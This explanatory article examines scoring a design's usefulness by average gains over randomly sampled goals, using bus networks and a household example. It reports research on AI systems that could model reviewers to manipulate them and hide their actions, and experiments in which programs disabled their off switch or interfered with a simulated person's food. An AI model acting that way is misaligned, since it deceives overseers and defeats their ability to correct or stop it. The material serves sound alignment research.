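# Judging usefulness by many randomly sampled goals instead of by a model of human users

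## Designing useful things without a model of the people who will use them

An AI system that designs things for people, such as bus networks or software, needs a standard for judging whether a result is useful. Developers usually get this standard from people, by training the system on human ratings or records of people's choices until it can predict what people will want. An alternative is to count a result as useful if it helps with many goals drawn at random, so the system never has to represent anyone's particular wishes. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of its appeal depends on the claim that an AI system is safer when it knows little about people.

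*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates that claim with an imaginary project in which developers want an advanced AI system to design the mass transit of a new city. They are not sure that the system is safe, so they run it in a sandbox (a closed test environment), first on data for a made-up city and then on data for stranger ones, to see whether it copes with unfamiliar conditions. It produces reasonable-looking designs, along with metrics and arguments in their favour. Reviewers then have to decide whether to run it on the real city and build the result. They can judge the designs only by how they look, so they might approve a bad design that looks good.

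Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far the reviewers should trust their own impression depends on whether the system contains a human model. A human model is any part of an AI system that represents what people want, approve of, believe or do. For example, a program that predicts whether a reviewer will approve a proposal is a human model, but a table of road lengths is not.

### Why leave people out

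What people want on reflection differs from what they approve of after a short look with limited information, and only their approval leaves a record that a machine can learn from. Approval is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a target that can diverge from the target when it is optimised. A system that searches for designs it predicts people will approve of may find ones that suit the reviewers at the expense of the passengers. The risk is greater if convincing bad designs are easier to produce than good ones.

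A system that knows only about roads, vehicles and timetables cannot use a model of its reviewers to win their approval, so their approval is better evidence that its design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this system to a student who studied the subject for an exam, whose marks show fairly well what the student knows. They compare a system that models its reviewers to a student who studied past papers and whose marks increasingly reflect skill at passing exams. They call what the second system lacks an independent audit. A check is more informative when the system's output shares less information with the judgement used to check it.

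Even if the system has no model of people, the audit is not fully independent. Developers who reject a flawed design will repair the system and try again, and over many rounds they may select a version that happens to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, but expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts once per round of repairs rather than throughout the system's own search.

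They argue similarly that a system with a good psychological model of its operators can predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook, and use this to hide what it is doing. Some readers found this too quick. One objected that a statistical model that predicts which crimes the police will solve is not close to planning the perfect crime. Garrabrant later restated the argument in terms of supervision. An overseer might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but it is much harder to tell whether its thinking about people is honest or manipulative. This version is more convincing because it does not require a harmless predictor to become manipulative by itself.

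An ordinary programming error could also reverse the sign of a system's objective, so that it pursues the opposite of what its developers intended. If the objective concerned abstract puzzles, the system would probably be useless, but if it concerned human preferences, the system would seek what people least want. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text natural. Because raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, the model learned to write fluent text of that sort. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a system without that information is less able to reach them. They do not claim that human models make errors more frequent.

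### What the designers lose

Kumar and Garrabrant concede, under the heading "Usefulness", that human preferences are also the main source of information about which behaviour is useful. Without a model of those preferences, somebody must turn a vague wish, such as a good bus network, into a task precise enough for a machine, either by hand or with the help of another system that has no human model. Objectives written by hand tend to omit things that people care about. Even if a machine excels at a precise task, such as proving theorems or assembling materials atom by atom, it remains unclear how anyone would use it to bring about a better future.

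Transit engineers regularly do this kind of translation, and their work shows how much of it people have to do themselves. Poudel and Li (2025), in *Learning to Design City-scale Transit Routes*, trained a program to lay out 16 bus routes for Bloomington, Indiana, but wrote its objective themselves. The score for a completed route rises with the share of travel demand, estimated from census data, that the network connects, and with the share of would-be passengers who board (the service rate). It falls with travel time and with duplication between routes. In a simulation that assumed high transit use, the program's network had a 25.6% higher service rate and 30.9% shorter waits than the city's existing routes.

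No part of the program predicts what a reviewer will like, but Poudel and Li had already decided what makes a good network, and they gave coverage twice the weight of boarding. The gains are also mostly in quantities that the objective rewarded, so they don't show whether residents would prefer the new routes.

Most studies of transit design treat demand as fixed, while some let it respond to the proposed network, according to *Transit Network Design with Two-Level Demand Uncertainties* (2026). That paper combines route optimisation with a learned model of riders' choices. This gives the designer a more realistic forecast, but it requires a model of the people who will use the network.

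Critics of the 2019 essay generalised the difficulty into an argument about performance. Each bit of information about what people want halves the set of possible system behaviours, and it takes a great many bits to arrive at the behaviour they want. A rule such as "prefer plans with small effects" supplies only a few. The most useful systems will be those that collect the most bits and interpret them correctly, and such systems will understand people very well, whether or not their developers set out to build a human model. On this view, developers who avoid human models limit how well their systems can perform, and in a competitive industry they will lose to developers who do not.

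The critics also thought that avoiding models of people would reduce oversight. When people supervise a system's reasoning as well as its output, their corrections give the system information about people. Developers who want to keep that information out must give up much of this supervision, and may end up with a system whose reasoning nobody understands.

Garrabrant answered both points by arguing only that some researchers should work on systems without human models. A system that models people may manipulate them, and a system that learned to reason without human guidance may reason in strange and dangerous ways. These risks differ in kind, nobody knows which is greater, and far fewer researchers were working on systems without human models. Garrabrant put a small but not negligible probability on such systems being enough to secure a good future. The argument does not rebut the critics'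 claim that these systems would be limited in performance.

The two sides were closer on which tasks suit the approach. They agreed that physics and engineering require little knowledge of people, unlike sales and marketing, which require a lot. They also agreed that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people even where feedback on reasoning cannot. A way of scoring results without relying on anyone's approval would therefore fill a gap.

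### Help with many goals

The proposal is to use a large collection of goals instead of a model of the users. A result counts as useful if it helps with many different goals, including goals nobody currently has in mind. A bridge easily meets this standard because it helps anyone who wants to reach the other bank, for whatever reason.

A goal here is a rule that assigns a value to outcomes. In technical work it is usually a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations or actions so that a program can try to maximize the total. It can also be a set of target states, such as every arrangement in which a certain box is on a certain shelf. Attainable value, which some papers call attainable utility, is how well someone or something pursuing a goal can achieve it from a given situation. A night bus raises a resident's attainable value for the goal of getting home after midnight, even if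 the resident never goes out. The usefulness of a result is the average gain in attainable value it brings across the sampled goals.

Alignment researchers first used random goals to limit side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, points out that it may be easy to reward a machine for making a widget, but it is hard to list and penalise everything the machine might damage on the way. Their method penalises the machine for changing its own ability to achieve randomly generated goals. These goals need not resemble anything people care about. *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes the goals in an earlier set of experiments as "totally random" and "nonsensical garbage".

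The usefulness score rewards increases in attainable value, whereas the side-effect penalty discourages changes in it. Success with the penalty is weak evidence that the score will work, because a machine can preserve many possibilities by leaving a room as it found it, without making anything useful.

A closer example comes from transit planning, where planners often justify a new line by predicting how many people will ride it decades from now. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker argues in *To Predict with Confidence, Plan for Freedom* (Human Transit, 2018) that nobody can know this, and that planners should ask how much a project expands people's freedom to travel. In *Some Doubts about Access Analysis* (Human Transit, 2021), he adds that "free people will surprise us" and that strong predictions of behaviour assume people are not really free.

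Walker does assume, in Human Transit's *Induced Demand*, that people are organisms that seek resources and try to spend little time and energy getting them. Beyond that, Walker's preferred measure, access, concerns only what people could do. The planner picks a starting point and a travel time, say 45 minutes, marks the area that a traveller can reach in that time, and counts the jobs, shops and schools inside it. Without needing to know which job anybody wanted, Walker's firm calculated that a first draft of new bus routes in Dublin would let the average resident reach 20% more jobs and other useful destinations within 30 minutes.

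In an exchange on Human Transit, the transport researcher Willem Klumpenhouwer objected that measuring access still involves assumptions about behaviour, because the planner has to decide which destinations count and assume that they will continue to matter. He suggested using a weighted basket of destinations. Walker agreed that choosing the weights would require judgement, but thought it would be great progress if planners argued mainly about those. Alex Karner of the University of Texas objected that access does not show how people use the system today, or how a change will affect the trips they currently need to make. Both objections also apply to the sampled-goal proposal, because somebody must choose the goals, and an average over possible goals can rise while a journey that someone depends on gets worse.

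### Three ambitions

"Without a human model" can describe at least three ambitions, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others:

- The system has no information about people at all.
- The system has no information about particular individuals.
- The system does not infer anyone's current goal.

Having no information about people at all is the hardest condition to meet, and it is probably impossible in transit design. As Kumar and Garrabrant note, the task is to move people, so describing it gives some information about them. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. One reply to their essay suggested that practically every concept we use to describe the world is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. A defender of the approach answered that the aim was to avoid certain hazards, not to achieve independence from people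 for its own sake, and that a definition only fundamental physics can satisfy is the wrong one.

The Bloomington program has no information about particular individuals, since its census data describe only trips between parts of the city. Under the broad definition, the data are still a thin human model because they represent what people do, and the trips people make now are evidence of what they want now. With Walker's measure, by contrast, a planner can use individual information, such as a named person's address, to calculate that person's access without inferring any goal.

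The case for independent audits depends on whether a system knows how its reviewers judge and where they go wrong. A system learns very little about that from counts of trips between city blocks. It learns more from a model that infers goals from behaviour, and a model trained to predict approval gives it exactly the information a deceptive designer would need. So a system can know a fair amount about people and still keep most of the safety benefit that Kumar and Garrabrant describe.

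A method that needs a little information about human preferences may turn out to need a lot. The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna discussed this problem for side-effect measures on the podcast AXRP (2021). If such a measure needs information about human preferences, building it may be no easier than teaching a machine human values. Krakovna was unsure, but saw a possible advantage in keeping the measure as a separate part of the reward function, which people might find easier to interpret. Goals drawn uniformly at random seem to avoid the problem because they contain no preferences, but whoever decides which outcomes the goals can refer to may already have used knowledge of people.

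## How the usefulness score is calculated

No single paper defines the usefulness score. Researchers who measure power, limit side effects or put a value on having choices have each used parts of it, and the formula below is a reconstruction of what their proposals share:

U(x) = E over g ~ D of [ V_g(with x) − V_g(without x) ]

Here x is the result, for example a battery, and D is the goal distribution, a list of possible goals with a probability for each. V_g is the attainable value for one goal, g, from that list. "E over g ~ D" means the average over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. To estimate this average, a program draws many goals from D, works out how well somebody could achieve each one with and without the battery, and averages the differences.

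That somebody is the solver, the person or program that pursues each sampled goal. The situation without the battery is the baseline. Whoever uses the formula must also put the goals on a common scale so that none dominates, and may combine the gains with a rule other than the plain average.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the closest published formula, a family of penalties. Each penalty takes the loss in value for each goal relative to a baseline, applies a function to it, multiplies by a weight and adds up the results. The penalty becomes the usefulness score if the weights are the goals' probabilities and if gains raise it and losses lower it.

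Researchers also use a similar average to train programs that must handle new tasks without further practice. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that this average is practical to calculate for several goal distributions, including one in which the rewards are pure noise. That work improves the solver while the surroundings stay the same, whereas the usefulness score keeps the solver fixed and changes the surroundings.

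### Preference for flexibility

Economists arrived at the same idea much earlier, by asking why people like to keep their options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose between menus, which are sets of items from which they will later pick one. Kreps assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone. Someone who already knew what they wanted would value the combined menu no more than the better of the two, because only the best item would matter to them. Kreps proved that people who choose in this way behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes and valued each menu by the expected value of its best item.

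For example, a diner is booking a restaurant for next week and expects to want fish with probability 0.6 and steak with probability 0.4. If the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, a fish restaurant is worth 0.6 and a steakhouse 0.4, but a restaurant that serves both is worth 1.

The usefulness score works like the diner example, with goals in place of tastes and the outcomes the solver can bring about in place of the menu. Average attainable value corresponds to the expected value of the best item, and a result is useful if it improves the set of attainable outcomes. But the diner is uncertain about their own tastes, whereas a randomly generated goal may be one that nobody will ever have. Kreps's theorem explains why people value options when they don't know what they will want, but it doesn't show that randomly generated goals are a good substitute for that uncertainty.

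### What an extra option is worth

The simplest goal distribution draws each outcome's value independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A solver that can reach only one outcome gets 0.5 on average. A solver that can reach k outcomes picks the one with the highest value. That value is below t only if all k values are below t, which has probability t^k. The expected highest value is therefore the integral of 1 − t^k from 0 to 1, which is k/(k+1).

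The solver gets 0.67 on average with two outcomes and 0.75 with three. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) obtain these figures for small artificial worlds in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and use them to measure power. They adjust the raw average by leaving out the reward for the solver's starting point, which it cannot influence, and by rescaling the total, which would otherwise grow without limit for a very patient solver.

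A tool that takes the solver from one reachable outcome to three scores 0.25, even though each new outcome is on average no better than the old one. The gain comes entirely from being able to choose. The gain from each extra option shrinks quickly, so the same tool scores much higher for a solver with few options than for one with many. A second option adds 0.17, but an eleventh adds less than 0.01.

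The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the values are independent of each other. Under that assumption, a second bus to the same town, painted a different colour, adds as much to the score as a bus to a different town.

### A battery and a glucose monitor

Suppose that a household has ten possible goals, all equally likely. Nine are everyday projects, each of which it achieves with probability 0.5. The tenth is keeping a diabetic member of the household well, which it achieves with probability 0.2. A battery would raise eight of the nine everyday goals to 0.6. A glucose monitor would raise the health goal to 0.9 and leave the others as they are. Which of the two is more useful depends on the rule for combining the goals:

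| Rule | Battery | Glucose monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Gain in log2 of the sum of squared probabilities | 0.47 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Rise in the lowest probability | 0 | 0.3 |

The average favours the battery because eight gains of 0.1 add up to 0.8, slightly more than the monitor's single gain of 0.7.

The logarithmic rule comes from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which derives its general form from axioms about human power. Each doubling of the sum of squares counts as one bit, so somebody who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has three bits of power. The sum is 2.29 at the start, 3.17 with the battery and 3.06 with the monitor.

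Squaring gives extra credit for reliability. One goal that is certain to be achieved adds 1 to the sum, while two goals with even odds add only 0.5 in total. Heitzig and Potham chose squares over other exponents partly for symmetry. With squares, a person who fully controls which of k outcomes happens scores log2 k, and a person who can only watch as one is picked at random scores −log2 k. In the household, squaring helps the monitor, but not enough to put it ahead.

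The last rule uses only the probability of the goal least likely to be achieved. The battery doesn't help with the health goal, so the lowest probability stays at 0.2. With the monitor, the lowest probability is 0.5, for the nine everyday goals.

Sampling goals does not determine which rule is right. The average makes sense for a household that will have one of the ten goals, doesn't yet know which, and wants the best odds. It makes less sense if the ten goals belong to ten different people, one of whom is ill. Even under the average, the battery leads so narrowly that giving health slightly more weight would reverse the result.

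### How capable the solver is

The calculation so far assumes that the household makes good use of what it has. If the household forgets to charge the battery one time in four, each of the eight gains falls from 0.1 to 0.075, and the battery's score falls to 0.06. If the monitor sounds its alarm without help, it keeps its score of 0.07 and now ranks above the battery. But if nobody knows what to do when the alarm sounds, the monitor scores zero.

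Many papers avoid this problem by assuming a perfect solver, which always takes the best available action. This can produce odd results, such as a solver that can win the lottery because it can buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues use this example to explain why they also calculate power for weaker solvers, and they construct a small world in which the choice of solver reverses the ranking.

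In that world the solver first goes left or right. The left leads to two outcomes, both easy to find. The right leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomical number, and every other action leads to the third. If outcomes have random values between 0 and 1, a perfect solver does better on the right, averaging 0.75 against 0.67 on the left. A solver that has learned by trial and error will almost certainly not have found the two rare actions, so it can reach only one outcome on the right, worth 0.5 on average, and does better on the left.

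In the same world, assuming a perfect solver distorts the score for information. Counting both sides, a solver that knows only the three easy outcomes gets 0.75 on average, and one that knows all five gets 0.83. Instructions for the two rare actions therefore raise the first solver's average by 0.08, but they add nothing for a perfect solver, which already knows what they contain. A designer who assumes perfect solvers will undervalue manuals, maps and teaching.

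More options can even lower the score if the solver chooses imperfectly and the logarithmic rule applies. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who usually picks the option they want but sometimes picks another by mistake. If this person is ten times as likely to pick the wanted option as any particular other one, they get what they want 83% of the time with three options, 56% with nine, and only 10% with ninety. Their power is 1.06 bits with three options, peaks at 1.47 bits with nine, and is slightly below zero with ninety. This fall depends on squaring the probabilities, since their plain sum would keep rising as options were added.

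A realistic solver requires a human model in the broad sense, which brings back some of what the proposal was meant to leave out. The system has to know, for example, how often a household forgets to charge a battery, or how long a menu it can cope with. Heitzig and Potham accept this. Their AI system has a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, but no beliefs about which goals people actually have. Scoring with a perfect solver requires no such model, which is probably the best argument for it, but the resulting scores don't describe any real user.

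The score also depends on whether the solver is a person or the machine itself. The side-effect penalty in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) counts gains in the machine's own abilities as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from avoiding being switched off, because the robot would be keeping abilities it would otherwise lose. Krakovna and colleagues tested both versions in a simple simulated world, measuring change against what would happen if the program did nothing. Programs penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while programs penalized for any change did not. With the machine as solver, the usefulness score would count disabling the switch as useful.

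### What would have happened otherwise

Changing the baseline can also reverse the household's ranking. If the household already owns a battery and a second one would add nothing, the second battery scores 0 and the monitor still scores 0.07. If a nurse already visits and keeps the health goal at 0.7, the monitor adds only 0.2 to that goal and its score falls to 0.02.

In both cases the change affects what the new device can add. Subtracting a different number from both scores would not change their ranking, because when two results are compared for the same household at the same time, V_g(without x) is the same for both and cancels out. V_g(without x) still determines whether a result counts as an improvement. For example, a bus network that falls 10% short of the best possible network might be better or worse than the one a city has now.

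Using the situation before the result arrives as the baseline credits or blames the result for things that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, many earlier situations become unreachable. Programs penalised for being able to reach fewer situations than at the start took the sushi off the belt so that the person couldn't eat it. They left the sushi alone when the baseline was what would have happened if they had done nothing.

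In another test, a program earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back so that it would break. It did this because an intact vase counted as a departure from that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with having done nothing from the start. A usefulness score needs this fix less, since it would normally count an intact vase as a gain.

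The sushi problem is harder to remove from the usefulness score. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward a program for how well it could achieve future goals, drawn uniformly from all the states of its world. Some of those goals involve food, so the program has a reason to take food away from somebody who is about to eat it. Subtracting the do-nothing baseline would not remove this reason, because the food goals are easier to achieve if nobody eats the food.

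In a world without chance events, their solution caps the program's credit for each goal at the level that would have been attainable by default. This works well for a machine whose job is to avoid damage, but it cannot work for a score meant to recognise improvements, because the battery, the monitor and every other invention would score zero.

Another difficulty is that much of "what would have happened otherwise" is what people would have done. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define baseline value as the value attained if nobody deploys the AI agent. They point out that this baseline usually carries information about human preferences, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and will keep doing so. In their toy example, the baseline is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state people have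 already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would still make. A course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences is worth 0.

A developer who wants an accurate baseline for a new bus line must therefore predict whether residents would otherwise buy cars, share lifts or move house, which again requires a human model. Using the city as it is today as the baseline avoids this forecast, but it credits the bus line with improvements that residents would have made without it. Random actions are also a poor baseline. Marklund and colleagues note that they barely matter in some environments and could do great damage in others, so the comparison would mean different things in different environments.

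### Putting goals on one scale

The numbers in a reward function have no natural unit. Making a goal worth 100 points instead of 1 doesn't change how a solver pursues it, but it makes the goal count a hundred times as much in an average. *Conservative Agency* deals with part of this problem by dividing the whole penalty by the total value attainable if the machine does nothing. This makes penalties comparable across situations, but a goal with huge numbers can still dominate the others because it dominates both the penalty and the total. This problem did not arise in the experiments because every random goal assigned values between 0 and 1.

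Heitzig and Potham put every goal on the same scale from the start. They define a goal as a set of target states, and its attainable value is the probability of reaching one of them, discounted for delay. No goal can score above 1, no matter how strongly someone wants it.

The discount determines whether speed affects the score. If each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 10%, a destination ten steps away has a value of 0.35 and one five steps away has a value of 0.59, so a bus that halves the journey scores well. Without a discount, both destinations have a value of 1, and the faster bus scores zero unless it reaches somewhere residents could not reach before.

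A common scale still involves a judgement about importance, because it treats fully achieving any goal as equally valuable, whether the goal is finishing a jigsaw or staying alive. Each goal contributes its probability multiplied by its value to the average, so changing the scale would have the same effect as changing the probabilities. Economists have met this problem in the work that followed Kreps. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, observes that existing models of choice between menus could not separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about which tastes they would have.

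The score also depends on how a designer divides up the goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variants than others, which distorts the total. If a list contains twelve versions of "charge a device" and one of "stay well", charging has twelve times the weight of staying well, even though every entry is equally likely and on the same scale.

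## Choosing which goals to sample

To calculate how useful a result is for "many random goals," a designer must first specify the distribution the goals are drawn from. Two reasonable distributions can produce opposite rankings of the same results.

Suppose that the residents of a village have no way to travel beyond it, and the council can pay for one bus line. The street line would serve three neighbouring stops on a shopping street. The hospital line would serve a hospital on one side of the village and a college on the other. A resident's average gain in attainable value depends on how the council draws the goals:

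| How the council draws goals | Street line | Hospital line |
|---|---|---|
| An independent value for every place | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| The same value for neighbouring stops | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| One of ten places as the destination | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Destinations from trip records | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In the top two rows, each goal gives every place a value between 0 and 1, and the best of k independent values averages k/(k+1). Counting the village, the street line gives residents four places to choose from and the hospital line three. If the street stops always share one value, they count as a single place and the hospital line has the higher average. In the third row, each goal is to reach one of ten places in the district, all equally likely. The last row uses invented records in which 10% of trips go to the street and 25% to the hospital or the college.

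### Random values and random targets

Machine-learning researchers face the same choice in zero-shot reinforcement learning, where they train a program to handle new goals without further practice. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the reward functions the program will later receive as draws from a distribution unknown during training. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, addresses this by choosing a distribution, called a prior, and optimising the program's average performance over it.

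The least structured of these priors is white noise, which gives every situation an independent random reward:

β(r) ∝ exp(−½ Σ ρ(s) r(s)²)

Here β(r) is the probability density of the reward function r, and ρ(s) is the share of the program's data that comes from situation s. The reward in each situation follows a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1/ρ(s). Even white-noise rewards therefore depend on how someone chose the data, because a situation that makes up 1% of the data typically has rewards, positive or negative, about five times as large as one that makes up 25%.

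A smoother prior makes large jumps in reward unlikely:

β(r) ∝ exp(−½ [average of (r(s) − r(s′))² + α × average of r(s)²])

In the first average, s and s′ are consecutive situations in the data. The small positive number α stops all the rewards from drifting up or down together without limit. This prior makes the values of the three street stops more similar if people walk from one to the next. It measures closeness by movement, so a pharmacy and the bar next door get similar values, but two pharmacies at opposite ends of a city may not.

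Goals can also have a single target, s*, which the program draws from its data:

r(s) = 1/ρ(s*) if s = s*, and 0 otherwise

The factor 1/ρ(s*) is there for continuous worlds, where the chance of hitting one exact point is usually zero and the goal would otherwise be worth nothing. In a world with a limited number of places, the factor also cancels out popularity, because a place that is ten times as common in the data becomes the target ten times as often but the reward for reaching it is a tenth as large. A council that wanted popular destinations to count for more would have to remove the factor.

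A more flexible version adds up several such targets, each with a random weight:

r(s) = c × Σ wᵢ × [1/ρ(sᵢ*) if s = sᵢ*, and 0 otherwise]

The weights wᵢ can be negative, so a goal might be to reach the college and stay away from the motorway. The constant c scales the rewards. With one target of weight 1, the goal is the same as the single-target goal. With very many targets, weights drawn from a bell curve and suitable scaling, it becomes white noise. Errands look more like a few weighted targets than like white noise, under which a resident would care about every place in the district.

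Random neural networks are another source of goals. The designer gives a network random weights θ and uses its output as the reward, r(s) = f_θ(s). Similar inputs usually produce similar rewards, so the designer's choice of inputs shapes the goals. If the input contains a stop's coordinates but not whether it has a ramp, the reward cannot depend directly on the ramp. Ollivier notes that earlier researchers used such networks and that it is unclear how much their results depend on the choice of network.

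### Why the best program may check only two places

Ollivier shows that for some of these priors, the program with the best average performance behaves oddly. A practical program can't store a separate plan for every possible goal, so it reduces each goal to a short summary and acts on that.

Suppose the summary is a single number, called one feature, and the prior is Gaussian (built from bell curves), as white noise and the smooth prior are. Suppose also that the program can go anywhere and is patient enough that travel time hardly matters. The best program then checks the reward in two places, goes to the better one and stays there, ignoring the rest of the goal.

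To calculate its summary z, the program multiplies the reward in each place by a fixed coefficient φ(s) and averages the results over its data. From z alone, its best estimate of the reward in each place is z × φ(s). It should therefore go where φ is largest if z is positive and where φ is smallest if z is negative, so it ends up in one of the same two places whatever the goal. Coefficients on other places only make the comparison between these two less accurate, so training drives them to zero, and z becomes the difference between the rewards in the two places.

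For example, suppose a hundred places are equally common in the data and have independent rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A program that uses its one number to compare two places and goes to the better one gets 0.56 on average. If it instead compares fifty places with the other fifty and goes to a place in the better half, it gets only 0.08. A program that could read the whole goal would get about 2.5.

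This behaviour persists when rewards are smooth, but the smoothness affects which two places the program checks. Neighbouring places have similar rewards, so comparing distant ones is more informative.

The program is doing what its objective rewards. Ollivier concludes that if people find the behaviour undesirable, the prior doesn't match the goals they care about. If a designer uses such a program as the solver, a bus to any third place would get a usefulness score of zero, since the solver would never take it. A perfect solver that reads the whole goal avoids the problem, but is impractical in a large world.

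Ollivier proposes mixing priors as one remedy. With single-target goals, a program whose coefficients are zero almost everywhere would miss most of the targets. A program with a different coefficient for every place does better, because its summary identifies the target. Mixing is easy because training can alternate between the two kinds of goal, but Ollivier does not know how much it would help.

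Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for variance, so that the program avoids doing very badly on some goals. Under white noise, this penalizes spending too much time in a few places. Before the program learns anything about the goal, its average reward has a variance of 1 if it stays in one place and 0.25 if it divides its time equally among four. Ollivier found no obvious way to add the penalty to the main training method, though it fits more easily into a related one. The penalty also seems wrong for bus passengers, because a resident who needs a doctor gains nothing by spending a quarter of the day at each of four stops. Mixed priors look more promising for a usefulness score, although someone still has to choose the proportions.

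### Goals that nothing can affect

Ollivier argues that a program can learn a meaningful description of its world from uninformative goals, because the structure comes from how the world works. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) found that such goals can make learning much harder in practice. They studied goals of the form r(s) = φ(s)·z, where φ(s) is a list of d learned features, such as speed or posture, and z is a list of weights. Many methods draw z uniformly from all directions. Others, including the one in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), draw half their goals that way and half from situations in the data.

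Bendib and colleagues calculated how much a typical goal distinguishes between different ways of behaving. Averaged over uniformly drawn goals, the variance in reward between behaviours is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

Each λ measures how much the possible behaviours differ in one direction of the feature space. A walking robot has a limited range of behaviours. If extra features add no new differences between them, going from 50 features to 1,000 makes this variance twenty times smaller. Most goals then reward combinations of features that the robot can barely influence, and noise in the training process hides the small differences that remain.

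Their alternative takes random stretches of recorded behaviour, adds up the features in each and uses the totals as weights for new goals. They tested it on a simulated cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. It improved performance by 20% on average, doing better in 13 of 15 comparisons and about the same in the other two. With 750 or 1,000 features, programs trained on uniform goals failed almost completely on the cheetah and the walker, while the alternative remained fairly stable. Mixing uniform goals back in made almost every method worse.

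Including goals that none of the options can affect makes usefulness scores harder to estimate, but it doesn't change how the options rank by their exact scores. If 999 goals in 1,000 concern things that no bus can affect, every bus line's exact score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. But a council that estimated the scores from 1,000 sampled goals would base its ranking on roughly one of them.

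The recordings in the main experiments came from a program built to explore, so they contained no information about people, but people chose the test tasks, which included running, walking, jumping and flipping. A sampler can therefore get closer to the tasks people choose just by concentrating on what is physically possible. This is harder for a city, where most records of behaviour are of people. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrepresent behaviour that is possible but rare in the data.

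### When every option gets the same score

White noise causes a more basic problem if the solver has to discover what its goal rewards. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem about algorithms that look for a good option by testing one at a time, never testing the same one twice. All such algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options.

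For example, if three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, there are eight possible arrangements. Any algorithm that opens two different boxes finds at least one 1 in six of the eight. Choosing the second box after seeing what is in the first doesn't help, because the first box contains no information about the others.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses an algorithm's performance as a sum over problems:

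P(performance | algorithm) = Σ P(f) × D(f, algorithm)

P(f) is the probability of facing problem f, and D is the probability that the algorithm achieves the given performance on it. An algorithm does well if it suits the problems that are likely to come up. Researchers usually choose between prediction methods by testing them on data they held back and keeping the most accurate. A related theorem by Wolpert implies that keeping the least accurate would work equally well on average over all problems, so nobody can prove that even this standard scientific practice is better without an assumption about P(f).

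Under this distribution, better search software would therefore get the same usefulness score as random guessing. A bus line would still score higher than no bus line, because a resident who knows what each place is worth benefits from having more to choose from, and one who has to try places one by one benefits from being able to try more of them. The theorem is a serious problem when scoring tools that search or learn, but a much less serious one when scoring tools that extend what people can reach.

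Wolpert stresses that the uniform distribution is a device for proving theorems, and does not recommend it as a description of the world. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if every reshuffling of the values among the options produces another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, reshuffling the values of the street stops would destroy the similarity between neighbours. But Wolpert points out that choosing an algorithm requires knowing how the distribution of real problems differs from uniform, not just that it does.

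If goals assign value to a whole history of actions and observations, not just to where it ends, even a solver with perfect information about its goal can get the same score for very different options.

Suppose a robot has two buttons and acts for three steps. On the first step, the left button permanently disconnects its motor and the right button keeps it running. Either way, the robot can then press its buttons in four different sequences over the remaining two steps. These lead to four different places if the motor is running, but leave the robot where it is if the motor is disconnected.

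If each goal assigns an independent random value between 0 and 1 to every final place, keeping the motor is worth 0.8 on average and disconnecting it is worth 0.5. If each goal assigns these values to histories instead, both options are worth 0.8, because even with a dead motor, pressing left twice is a different history from pressing left and then right, and a random goal may give either one a high value. In a world without chance events, two options have the same average value whenever they lead to equally many histories.

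If randomly sampled goals can reward any sequence of steps, a bridge is useless, because a traveller who cannot cross the river can still take just as many steps along the bank. The bridge becomes useful again if goals can refer only to where the traveller ends up. This seemingly obvious restriction reflects a judgement about people, who usually care more about reaching the other bank than about the order of their steps.

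### Weighting goals by simplicity

A designer who doesn't want to exclude any goals could instead give simple goals more weight:

D(g) ∝ 2^(−K(g))

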